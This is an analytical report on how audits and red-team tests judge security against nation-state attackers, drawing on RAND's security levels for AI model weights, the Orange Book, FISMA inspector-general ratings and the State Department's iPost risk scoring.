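# Compliance-based and threat-informed security against nation-state attackers

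## How an audit and an attack test judge security

Compliance-based and threat-informed security are two ways to decide whether an organisation's computer systems are safe enough. In the compliance-based approach, an authority lists required safeguards and the organisation shows that it has put them in place. In the threat-informed approach, the organisation designs its defences around the known goals and methods of particular attackers, then has someone attack the system to see whether the defences hold. Most large organisations do some of both, but a system can pass under one approach and fail under the other. This disagreement matters most when the attacker is a powerful state's intelligence service. Government departments, banks and software companies have faced that problem for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models now face it too, because anyone who copies a model's weights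 (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

### Controls, audits and red teams

A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or forbidding anyone to copy a certain file to a laptop. A control baseline is the minimum set of controls that a given class of system must have, so a payroll database and a public website will usually have different baselines. An auditor, ideally someone independent of the people who run the system, compares the system with its baseline by reading policies, interviewing staff, inspecting the settings on some of the machines, and recording which controls are there.

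In US government practice, a system that passes an audit still needs a senior official to review the evidence and sign an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the remaining risk. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985) warned that a product's rating did not amount to approval for any particular use, and left that decision to a designated official. An official may accept a system with known gaps because the work is urgent, or refuse one that has every control on the list. An authorisation therefore shows that an official accepted the remaining risk, but it is only indirect evidence of how large that risk was.

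A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would. The team and the organisation agree beforehand on an objective, such as copying a particular file, and a starting point, which may be the open internet or an ordinary employee's account. The team then tries whatever the rules allow, including sending deceptive emails, using stolen passwords, exploiting outdated software and, sometimes, walking into the building. It stops when it reaches the objective or runs out of time. Managers often keep the exercise secret from the staff who watch for intrusions, so it also tests detection.

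### What each result proves

An audit supports the claim that a given control was present, on a given date, on the items the auditor examined. An attack test supports a claim about whether a team with a certain level of skill, amount of time and starting access reached a given objective. The system's owner wants to know that a specific attacker will not get in, which neither claim quite establishes.

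An audit can confirm that a control is present without showing that it stops attackers. Suppose a company requires a second proof of identity on every account, and an auditor correctly records this. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the login software, or finds another copy of the data on a forgotten server, may never encounter the control. The US research organisation RAND includes both routes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how attackers might steal AI models. It also cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Even a flawless audit of the company's own machines would have missed the flaw, because the employee's computer was not one of them.

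An attack test provides much stronger evidence when the team succeeds than when it fails. If the team succeeds, at least one path to the objective exists, and any attacker with comparable skill and access could presumably find it, though there may be other paths the test did not reveal. If the team fails, a better team might still have succeeded, or the same team with another month. The failure could also be due to chance, since a team that gets in half the time will fail three independent attempts in a row one time in eight.

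Red teams also work under limits that real attackers ignore, including the law, the client's budget and the need to avoid breaking anything important. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by US intelligence and military agencies, partly because, it argues, commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of state operations. If Nevo is right, a commercial red team's failure to get in is only weak evidence that a state would fail.

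### A sampling example

Audits have a further weakness, which is simple arithmetic. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines and 1% of them, that is ten, have a dangerous setting, perhaps an administrator's password that nobody changed from the factory default. An auditor picks 25 machines at random. Each has a 99% chance of being sound, so the probability that all 25 are sound is

0.99^25 ≈ 0.78.

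If the auditor never picks the same machine twice, the chance of finding none of the ten is 77.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to inspect about 260 machines. Even then, finding one would leave up to nine others in place unless it prompted a check of the rest.

The attacker needs only one vulnerable machine and can search far more widely than an auditor who samples 25. Scanning software can try every machine it can reach with little effort, and the attacker can keep returning for months. An attacker who tried only 25 machines at random would have the same odds as the auditor. An auditor with similar software could also avoid sampling by reading the setting on all 1,000 machines. Sampling remains a problem for controls that no tool can read, such as whether staff challenge strangers in the corridor.

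A red team does not solve the problem either. If it gets in through the first faulty machine it finds, it will probably continue towards its objective, and the organisation may not learn about the other nine.

### What a state can do that a criminal usually cannot

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack methods that could help someone steal model weights. It then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker. Eight methods were likely infeasible for amateurs, criminal groups and disgruntled employees but feasible for leading states. An organisation that prepares only for ordinary crime may have no defence against those eight, and no obvious reason to notice the gap.

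States differ from criminals first in their access to unknown flaws. A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix because its maker does not know about it. Criminals find or buy some of these, but a state can keep a stock of them. Requiring staff to install updates promptly is a sound control against most attackers, but it does nothing about a flaw that has no update. RAND also cautions against judging security by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or discover, but an intelligence service that already has it can use it on another target for far less.

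States can also compromise a supplier, so that the victim installs the attacker's code or equipment through its own approved process. They can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of their own people hired. A recruited employee has a valid password and a legitimate reason to be in the building, which defeats many of the controls on a typical list. Physical methods include breaking in, tapping lines and reading data from the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

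State attackers are also patient. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted believed that the great majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known breaches therefore tends to understate the number of state attacks.

Non-state attackers can use each of these methods too. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device costs about $180. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the same framework from model weights to the research ideas behind the models. Its experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every category of attacker, but tampering with hardware as much harder for the weaker ones. The strongest services seem to differ in being able to use all of these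 methods in one operation, with specialists for each, and turn to another when one fails.

### Five categories of attacker and five security levels

RAND gives rough figures for these differences. It categorises operations rather than the organisations behind them, because a capable state may spend very little on a minor target. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can stop operations in the matching category.

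| Category of operation | People and time | Budget, up to | Other resources | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2: likely to stop most |
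| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3: likely to stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from varied professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely to stop most |
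| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The promise also weakens towards the bottom of the table, where RAND says only that a claim of security at SL5 would be plausible.

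The levels combine the two approaches. Each level is defined by outcomes, so a system is at SL4 if it can likely stop most OC4 operations. But each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that experts think such a system would need at a minimum, which closely resembles a control baseline. At SL2, the weights must be stored only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds the measures in an existing US government standard for protecting sensitive information, and SL4 adds the strictest of the ordinary federal requirements for cloud services. The benchmarks also include attack tests from SL2 onward, and by SL3 these tests require an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

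RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, though an organisation could still treat them as a checklist. It also says that money spent against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. A company with excellent software security might still lose its model weights to a bribed engineer.

The link between the listed security measures and the outcomes they are meant to achieve rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed only about the lower levels. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A private company probably could not settle this by experiment, because a realistic test of SL5 would need roughly 1,000 people and a billion dollars.

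The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in four and eight layers one in 256. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, which is hard to check. If a single administrator held the keys to all eight, they would not be independent, and an auditor who counted eight layers might not notice.

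In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart personally estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

### The tiger teams and the Orange Book

The debate over whether to judge security by checklists or by attacks is about as old as shared computers. In the 1960s the US military began buying computers that many people could use at once, and had to ask whether a user without clearance could read another user's secrets. A Defense Science Board panel under the computer scientist Willis Ware reported in 1970 that operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test every possible condition. In 1972 a second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, reviewed the record of "tiger teams", the red teams of the day. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts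 that these teams had succeeded every time they tried to bypass an existing system's controls.

One target was Multics, a system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to develop and that was designed with unusual attention to security. A developer recalls on Multicians, a website about the system's history, that a team from the Air Force and the research contractor MITRE broke in sometime between 1972 and 1974. At a meeting afterwards, the team handed over a slip of paper with the developer's password on it.

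The Anderson panel thought that repairing each hole as the teams found it would be difficult, expensive and probably futile, because closing the known holes proved nothing about those that remained. It wanted the military to build new systems around a core of security software small and simple enough to analyse completely. Written evaluation criteria grew out of that programme, but only partly from the panel's reasoning. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how funding for the main Air Force project collapsed by 1976, and how the Pentagon later turned from paying for secure systems of its own to evaluating commercial products. It then needed criteria that manufacturers could read and build to.

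The result was the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It sorted products into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A (verified protection), and gave buyers a "yardstick" for how far to trust them. It kept attack tests. For division C, its guidelines called for at least two testers, who had to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend twenty hours at the machine. For division A, they called for at least three testers, 25 attacks and fifty hours per tester, over three to six months.

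The Department of Defense's testing requirement for division A comes to at least 150 hours at the keyboard. One hundred people working for a year, as in RAND's OC4, would put in roughly 200,000 hours. The department also required formal mathematical analysis of the design, so it did not rely on testing alone. But the comparison suggests that if testers fail to break into a system in 150 hours, that is little evidence that it could withstand a determined state.

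The government and manufacturers invested heavily in these evaluations but eventually, Lipner writes, largely abandoned the scheme. The signed approval to operate, however, remained in use. The Ware panel had anticipated it in 1970, in a form that Lipner considers not radically different from recent military practice, and civilian agencies also came to rely on it under the rules that implement FISMA, the 2002 federal information security law.

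## FISMA and the critique of paperwork security in US agencies

Since 2002, US law has required federal agencies to secure their computer systems largely through the compliance-based approach. The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) required every agency to run a security programme and report on it each year. It also required each agency's inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but independently of its managers, to evaluate the programme. Congress revised the law in 2014 and kept the initials. The reports are a long public record of how well the government has met its own list of controls. For most of the time since 2002, people who worked under the law have complained that it is better at producing paperwork than at improving security.

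### The steps from category to yearly report

Suppose an agency is building a database of people who receive disability payments. Its staff first categorise the system by rating how much harm would follow if someone read the data without permission, if someone altered it, or if the system became unavailable. Each kind of harm is rated low, moderate or high, and the highest rating sets the category of the whole system. If a leak would do moderate harm and a day's outage very little, the database is a moderate system.

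The category determines the baseline. Staff take the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue, and adjust them to fit the system. They put the controls in place and write a security plan that explains how the database meets each one. Assessors then compare the system with the plan and report their findings to a senior official, who decides whether to sign an authorisation to operate.

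If the official signs despite known gaps, the agency records them in a "plan of action and milestones", which lists each weakness, what it will take to fix it, the target dates and the progress so far. If two of the database's servers run outdated software, the agency might plan to replace them by next June and keep using them until then.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, listed agencies' duties under the 2002 law in *Weaknesses Persist at Federal Agencies* (2005). Agencies had to keep an inventory of their major systems, test the controls on each one at least once a year, and, as the last step, report to Congress and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

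A system's impact category does not depend on who might attack it. A register of government scientists' foreign travel and a register of fishing licences could both be rated moderate, although a foreign intelligence service would probably want only the first. Both would then start with the same list of controls. FISMA requires agencies to assess risk periodically, and staff can add controls when they expect a capable attacker, but only if someone thinks to ask for them.

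### Why officials might put documents first

By 2005, agencies were reporting that they carried out more and more of the practices FISMA required, yet GAO found pervasive weaknesses across the 24 major agencies, including in basic controls such as limits on who could access which data. In the same period, the House Committee on Government Reform published report cards that turned the agencies' FISMA results into letter grades. Several large departments failed, including Defense and Homeland Security.

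Bruce Brody, a former security chief at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Energy, and Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, were among the practitioners who blamed paperwork. Their complaint is easiest to assess as a claim about incentives. Overseers can count security plans, signed authorisations and training certificates, but not intrusions that never happened. A missing plan will lower this year's score, while a badly configured server may do no visible damage for years. Officials responsible for the score will therefore tend to move money and staff towards documents, even if everyone involved is honest.

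If a security office had one analyst free for a month, the analyst could either finish four overdue security plans or search the network for unrecorded machines. Finishing the plans would raise the agency's completion rate. The search would probably do more to hinder an intruder, but each machine the analyst found would add a weakness to the agency's records and make its figures worse.

If this argument is right, agencies should have complete documentation but do little testing. The fiscal 2022 figures in GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) fit that prediction. The 23 large civilian agencies ran 6,218 systems. Officials had authorised 5,959 (95%) of these systems, but red teams had attacked only 318 (5%). Ten of the 23 agencies had no red team.

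However, the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Every system needs an authorisation, whereas many of the government's measures of attack testing set no target, and a red team exercise costs far more than signing an authorisation. Agencies would probably have tested few systems even if paperwork had taken no staff away from other work. They were also doing more than writing plans, since they reported using a second proof of identity on 85% of their systems and encrypting stored data on 79%.

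The officials who carried out the law were also fairly positive about it. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) drew on interviews with chief information officers and security chiefs at 24 agencies. Officials at 14 agencies said FISMA had improved their security programmes to a great extent, and those at the other ten said to a moderate extent. These officials are not neutral, because a legal duty helps security chiefs win money and attention within the agency. But they also have to deal with the paperwork, and they could have told Congress's auditors if it had made their programmes worse.

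An agency that only produced documents did not meet all of FISMA's requirements. The 2002 law also required yearly tests of technical controls, and inspectors general had to test a representative sample of systems to see whether security practices worked.

### The 2014 revision and the five levels

Under the 2002 act, inspectors general determined whether an agency complied with the law and related policies. The revised law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, also required them to assess whether the agency's security programme was effective. According to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) from CIGIE, the federal inspectors general's council, inspectors had mostly been answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agency had given its workforce security training. Between 2015 and 2017, CIGIE,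 OMB and other bodies replaced these questions with a five-level maturity scale.

Fixing software flaws shows how the scale works. At level 1, staff install updates when someone remembers. At level 2, the agency has a written policy but applies it unevenly. At level 3, it applies the policy consistently but lacks good measures of whether it works. At level 4, it collects measures such as the number of days each fix takes and uses them to make changes. At level 5, the process is routine, and the agency regularly updates it as threats and technology change.

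OMB treats level 4 as effective, so an agency could apply all its policies consistently, reach level 3, and still be rated "not effective." That rating would mean that the agency did not measure its results well enough, and would not show that any control was missing.

Inspectors rate each measure, then combine the ratings into scores for five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting intrusions, responding to them and recovering afterwards. They use these scores to decide whether the programme is effective overall. The table shows their decisions for the 23 large civilian agencies. GAO leaves out the Department of Defense, which classifies its results and has its own approval process.

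| Fiscal year | Effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 17 |
| 2018 | 6 | 17 |
| 2019 | 5 | 18 |
| 2020 | 7 | 16 |
| 2021 | 5 | 18 |
| 2022 | 8 | 15 |

The first four rows correct an error in the accessible version of Franks (2022), testimony to Congress titled *Preliminary Results Show that Agencies' Implementation of FISMA Requirements Was Inconsistent*. A data table in that version swaps the two labels, which would make 16 agencies effective in 2020, but the testimony's text gives seven.

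Smaller agencies do better than large departments. CIGIE found that about 60% of the 84 to 86 agencies reporting each year had effective programmes from fiscal 2020 to 2023, with little change over the period. It suggested that large departments find it harder to apply one programme across many divisions. But large departments hold much of what a foreign state would want, so the government-wide figure probably overstates how well agencies would fare against one.

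Detection, which is essential against attackers who plan to stay for years, was the lowest-rated function at the large civilian agencies in fiscal 2022. The security of outside suppliers, a known route for state attackers, had the lowest government-wide score in 2021, 2022 and 2023 among the core measures that inspectors assess annually.

More recent ratings of individual agencies are also mixed. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, EPA OIG (2026), rated the agency at level 4 overall for fiscal 2025, with 19 of 25 measures at that level. The US Agency for International Development's information security program was effective up to 14 April 2025, as USAID OIG found in *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program Through April 14, 2025* (2026). The Small Business Administration (SBA) fell short. In *Report 26-10* (2026), SBA OIG rated the agency's incident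 response at the highest level but found that the agency had slipped in three other areas, including identity and access management.

The Department of Veterans Affairs failed its audit again for fiscal 2025. Auditors found deficiencies in fixing flaws, configuring machines, controlling access and several other areas, FedScoop reported. The department disputed the findings. Only two of the 19 recommendations were new, according to ExecutiveGov, and some of the others stemmed from problems that earlier audits had flagged. For fiscal 2026, auditors judged the IRS's cybersecurity programme not effective. Six of the seven systems they sampled had critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*.

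### Why the ratings are hard to compare

Inspectors may depart from the level 4 threshold if they think an agency's mission, resources or risks justify it. This discretion is reasonable, since a small agency with simple systems may not need expensive measurement, but it makes the verdicts hard to compare. In fiscal 2021 the EPA scored 3 in all five functions, and its inspector general rated it effective. The Department of Labor scored 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, but its inspector general rated it not effective.

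The method of adding up the scores also mattered. Until fiscal 2023, inspectors generally gave an area the level that occurred most often among its measures. CIGIE gives the example of an area with three measures at level 2 and four at level 4, which would come out at level 4. Since then inspectors have used averages. The same seven scores average

(3 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 7 ≈ 3.1,

so an area that once met the standard comfortably would now appear to fall well short of it, with no change in its security.

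In 2022 GAO recommended clearer guidance and a more precise overall rating than "effective" or "not effective". OMB did not agree, because it wanted inspectors to keep their flexibility, and its director later argued that the five levels already supplied the detail. That is partly true, because the full results show that the EPA and Labor scored differently. But a member of Congress who sees only the overall ratings would rank the two agencies in the wrong order.

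Agencies also complained about the measures that their own information officers report, which include hundreds of data requests. One agency gave GAO an example about encryption. Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine consist of a single server each, and all nine encrypt their stored data. The tenth has 100,000 devices holding sensitive data, none of it encrypted. The agency can report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, but the share of its devices that do so is

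9 / 100,009 ≈ 0.009%.

No one in this example has lied or broken a reporting rule, but a spy who wanted the data would target the tenth system.

Half of the 24 information offices that GAO surveyed, and ten of 23 inspectors general, thought the FISMA measures did not always accurately show whether a programme was effective. Fifteen of the offices wanted more attention to risk and less to compliance. Several officials in the inspectors' offices also thought audits should test how well an agency handles real attacks and give less weight to its ability to write policies. OMB replied that it could not change all the measures substantially from year to year without losing the ability to track progress. It also thought separate measures for large and small agencies would make comparison harder.

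Members of Congress from both parties tried again to revise the law in July 2023, when they announced a new bill (House Oversight Democrats, 2023). Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies, would have had to publish best practices on requiring penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break in. The bill also included regular briefings to Congress on zero trust, an approach that checks every request even from inside the network, according to Potomac Officers Club. A House committee approved the bill in March 2024, and a sponsor then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *House Oversight leaders file FISMA amendment for consideration in fiscal 2025 NDAA* (Friedman, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and in July 2026 inspectors were still reporting under the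 2014 law.

### Bad rules or broken rules

Most of the poor audit findings in the usual case against FISMA describe agencies that did not comply, so they are weak evidence that compliance does not work. For example, the tax service's staff broke the 30-day rule, so we can learn little from their case about whether following the rule would have stopped an attacker.

Other recent failures look similar. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but more than 75% of them missed its deadline for securing their cloud services, according to Starks (2026), *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. An inspector general concluded that CISA had no power to enforce its directives. OMB had also told agencies to inventory their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years later, only seven of 22 agencies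 had met all of OMB's requirements, and seven had not established an inventory, according to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026). An agency cannot protect devices it does not know it has, so this rule at least seems worth following.

GAO favoured this reading from early on. In 2005 it attributed the weaknesses mainly to agencies' failure to fully implement strong security programmes. When it later asked inspectors general about causes, 21 of 24 named poor management accountability as a factor and 19 named limited resources.

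Audit findings need careful interpretation because an audit is much better at finding violations of rules than flaws in the rules themselves. An auditor who compares a system with a list of controls will report the ones that are missing, but may have nothing to report if the list itself omits something important. One would therefore expect audits to find many missing controls whether or not the list was any good.

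Second, the paperwork critique also predicts broken rules. If staff spend their time on documents instead of fixing servers, the servers will stay unfixed and auditors will report it. Some of the ratings fit this account. In 2021, the ten highest-rated measures across the government all concerned security training and incident response, while those for machine settings and fixing flaws were among the lowest. Training may be easier to document than the state of every machine, but it is also much easier to do, so the ratings do not establish that paperwork is the cause. The inspectors' answers about causes do not resolve the question either, because the five causes that GAO reports from its questionnaire do not include time spent on documentation.

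The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, shows how hard it is to distinguish good security from good audit preparation. It scored 5 in four of the five functions in both fiscal 2021 and 2022. Its officials told GAO that their leaders considered it important to reach the top level, and that staff prepared checklists before each audit, based on recurring findings and the official measures. The checklists may well have led staff to fix real problems, but they may also have taught staff what auditors would look for, and either effect would raise the scores.

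Attack tests could distinguish between the two readings. Suppose a red team attacked 100 systems with large gaps in their required controls and 100 similar systems with every control in place, from the same starting point and with the same amount of time. If it reached its objective in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, the rules would be protecting systems, and the main problem would be that agencies break them. If it succeeded in 60 and 55, the difference could easily be due to chance, and full compliance would appear to offer little protection. The result might also depend on the attacker. If a commercial red team got the first result and a team with a state's tools got the second, the rules would be adequate against criminals but not against intelligence services.

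Investigations of real intrusions could provide similar evidence. For each intrusion, investigators would need to establish whether the attacker used a gap that the rules already prohibited, and whether the missing control would have stopped the attacker or only led them to try another route. The theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, where auditors had warned of missing controls, is an obvious case to examine. Total incident counts are much less useful. Civilian agencies reported 35,277 incidents in fiscal 2017 and 30,659 in fiscal 2022, but these totals include lost equipment and employees' misuse of systems, and agencies that detect intrusions poorly will report fewer than they suffer.

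Testing the incentive argument would require data on how staff spend their time. The critics would have strong evidence if agencies cut documentation, perhaps by having software check settings continuously, and then fixed flaws faster with the same number of people. If the freed hours went elsewhere and the flaws stayed open, weak management would be the better explanation.

Agencies already have some of the data for the first comparison. Red teams attacked 318 civilian systems in fiscal 2022, and each agency should know which required controls those systems lacked. GAO's figures include the number of exercises but not how many teams broke in. Even with those results, the comparison would be rough, because agencies may have chosen to test their most valuable systems or the ones they already worried about.

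## The State Department's daily risk scores

In 2008 the State Department began using software to check its computers every few days, grading each office on the results and relying less on written reports. This came close to a test of the incentive argument. The department had good reason to try it, because it had received four Fs and a D-minus in the first five years of Congress's FISMA grades.

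John Streufert, the department's chief information security officer, explained the change to senators in October 2009. According to the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *More Security, Less Waste* (2010), the department had spent $133 million in six years on 95,000 pages of reports about 150 major systems, or about $1,400 a page. Streufert objected that the reports were out of date within days, not that they were wrong. When the department compared two full scans of its network 15 days apart, it found 150 to 200 significant software changes a week. At the lower rate, there would be more than 23,000 changes in the three years between reports.

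### How iPost scored an office

The new scores came from iPost, a program the department had created in 2003 to monitor its Microsoft products. FedTech's *Ever Vigilant* (2010) describes how the department added risk scoring after 11 of its security organisations had spent two years agreeing on a common approach. Most of the data came from tools that administrators already used to manage their machines. Streufert told the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2010 that the department checked eight factors on every computer at least every 36 hours, and software settings every 15 days. It recalculated the scores daily and sent senior managers a letter grade each month.

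Each weakness added points, so a high score was bad. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) gives the charges as of August 2010:

| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| Known software flaw | Up to 10, depending on severity |
| Missing update | 3, 6, 9 or 10, depending on severity |
| Wrong security setting | Usually less than 1 |
| Old antivirus file | 6 a day, after six days' grace |
| Missing or unapproved version of a standard program | 5 |
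| User's password older than 60 days | 1 a day |
| Computer's own password older than 35 days | 1 a day |
| Management software not reporting properly | 100, plus 10 a day, after a grace period |
| No scan for flaws in 15 days | 5, plus 1 for each further week |
| No scan of settings in 30 days | 5, plus 1 for each further 15 days |

For each known flaw, the department took a public severity rating from 0 to 10, cubed it and divided by 100. Simply adding the ratings would have counted two flaws rated 4 the same as one rated 8, which is far more dangerous. Under the department's formula, the two flaws rated 4 add 1.28 points in total, while the one rated 8 adds 5.12.

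The department then divided an office's total by its number of machines. Take an invented embassy with 50 computers. Ten of them lack one critical update (10 points each), five have a flaw rated 8 (5.12 each), four lack a standard program (5 each), and the scanner has not reached two of them for 29 days (7 each). The embassy's score is

(10 × 10 + 5 × 5.12 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 7) / 50 = 159.6 / 50 ≈ 3.2.

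A hypothetical headquarters office with 1,000 computers and 2,000 points would score 2.0. It would have far more weaknesses in total, but fewer points per computer.

Averaging is fair to the people the department grades, but it can hide the weaknesses an attacker would look for. Five flaws of the highest severity on one server at the headquarters office would add 50 points to the office's total but only 0.05 to its average. Administrators could still see the server's score in iPost, but an ambassador who looked only at the office's grade would probably not learn of the flaws.

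The department graded leniently at first. An average of 40 points or less earned an A+, although a machine with four flaws of the highest severity would score 40. The department argued that offices would give up if nearly everyone began with a D or an F. By April 2010 about 250 offices had an A+, and Streufert made the grades three times harder to earn.

Managers also had to believe the scores were fair. In 2009, scanners kept finding an outdated version of Java in a program that headquarters supplied to embassies. The embassies could not fix it, so the department moved the points to the headquarters executive responsible for the software.

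### The fall in measured risk

The department reported that, between July 2008 and July 2009, measured risk fell by 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones. GAO's witness at the Senate hearing had no data to confirm or refute this. Moving points from embassies to headquarters would have lowered measured risk overseas but should have raised it domestically, so it probably does not explain why both fell so far.

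Staff seem to have used the system. GAO surveyed 73 offices, and 31 of the 40 that replied checked iPost at least weekly. Thirty-four found it very or moderately helpful for identifying flaws. Streufert said that about 60 people had written the old reports, while an estimated 4,135 people with significant security duties were protecting systems under the new system. According to FedTech, the offices received no extra budget for it. This is some of the best evidence for the incentive argument, though it does not show how many hours anyone moved from writing reports to fixing flaws.

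Recorded attacks rose as the risk scores fell. The department counted 2,104 incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first six months of 2010. Attackers may have been more active, or staff may have become better at noticing them, but the 90% drop in risk points clearly did not reflect an equal drop in attacks.

The department set aside its usual scale for a flaw in Internet Explorer. Chinese attackers had used the flaw as a zero-day against Google, and Microsoft released a fix on 21 January 2010, according to Tenable's *Being Pro-Active Against the "0-Day" Threat*. The department added 40 points for failing to install the fix in the first week, 80 in the second, and so on. By the House hearing in March, the penalty had reached 320. If the penalty applied to each machine, one unfixed computer would have added 6.4 points to the invented embassy's average, twice the embassy's score for everything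 else.

FedTech reports that the department patched systems in 84% of its embassies and other offices within seven days. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) reports that it patched 85% of computers within six days. By comparison, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute estimated that most agencies took three to four months to fix 65% of their critical flaws. FedTech dates the department's effort to April, well after Microsoft's January fix. The department dealt with two Internet Explorer flaws in succession, so the figures may describe the second.

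### GAO's review

GAO's 2011 review found that iPost helped staff decide what to fix first but did not give a complete view of the department's risks. iPost scored only Windows computers on the main unclassified network, not the network's firewalls, databases, or roughly 5,000 routers and switches. The department chose the score's ten components because data on them were readily available, and the components did not cover areas such as physical security and staff vetting.

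Coverage was patchy even for the Windows machines. GAO examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7% of the scans reached every Windows machine at the site, and 28% reached fewer than 40% of them. The number of computers being monitored ranged from about 84,000 to 121,000 in the department's reports.

Charging points for missed scans was sensible, but it had odd effects. In a sample report that GAO reproduced, about a third of one site's points came from missing data rather than known weaknesses. The department also deleted a machine's old scan results once they were too old to be useful. If the scanner could no longer reach a computer with 40 points of known flaws, the computer's score might therefore eventually fall to a few points for missed scans, even though nobody had fixed the flaws.

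GAO's more basic objection was that the department could not show how closely its points reflected the likelihood or consequences of an attack. A flaw added the same number of points whether it was on an ambassador's computer or one in a storeroom, even if a foreign intelligence service cared only about the ambassador's. Army researchers had a similar problem with their own monitoring system. CSIAC's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM)* explains that the system's score helped users rank machines but did not provide enough context to assess the risk that an attacker would compromise any one of them.

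One official told GAO that the letter grade helped him decide whether to fix flaws or do something else, and that he worked on the flaws if the grade was below an A. This is a reasonable way to spend limited time if the grade tracks risk. If it does not, people may stop fixing flaws too early, as they can after passing an audit.

The department replied that it was impossible to cover every area of security, and that the further documentation GAO wanted would have little value on a network that changed so quickly. GAO answered that it had not asked for complete coverage. It wanted officials to be careful about treating a lower score as lower risk, since the department also graded scores on a curve and moved points between offices.

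### Russian hackers in the email system

In November 2014 the State Department shut down its unclassified email worldwide. An official told the Associated Press that the outage was for security improvements and that no classified system was affected (published by PBS). Security firms traced the intrusion into the department's system to Cozy Bear, a group linked to one of Russia's spy agencies, according to the National Journal (2017). An official said the hackers had "owned" the system for months, according to a CNN report cited by Fortune (2015).

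More details emerged in 2017. Defenders from the National Security Agency (NSA) fought for 24 hours to remove the hackers. Each time the defenders cut the link between the malicious software and the server controlling it, the hackers set up a new one, according to the Washington Post account reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *It Took 'Hand to Hand' Cyber Combat*. *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, as saying that his agency could spy on the attackers' tools and tactics.

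Assuming the department was still scoring its machines as it had in 2010, iPost might have given some warning if the hackers came in through an old, unfixed flaw on a Windows computer that the scanner had covered. If they used a zero-day or tricked an employee into giving up a password, the first machine they reached could have had a perfect score.

The score would have been even less useful once attackers were inside, because none of its ten components measured whether an intruder was present. The antivirus component, for example, recorded the age of the antivirus file, not whether the program had found anything. An intruder who disabled the reporting tools would have added points to the score, but gaps in reporting were so common that staff might well have blamed another technical fault.

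The scoring may still have been useful despite the intrusion. Streufert said in Nextgov's *State Dept. Success Revealed* (2010) that 80% of the successful break-ins in the department's own penetration tests used known weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses removes the easiest ways in and leaves staff with fewer ordinary intrusions to deal with. But it would not necessarily have stopped 80% of the break-ins, because a tester who finds an easy way in has no reason to try a harder one. A state that finds the easy ways closed usually has the resources to keep trying.

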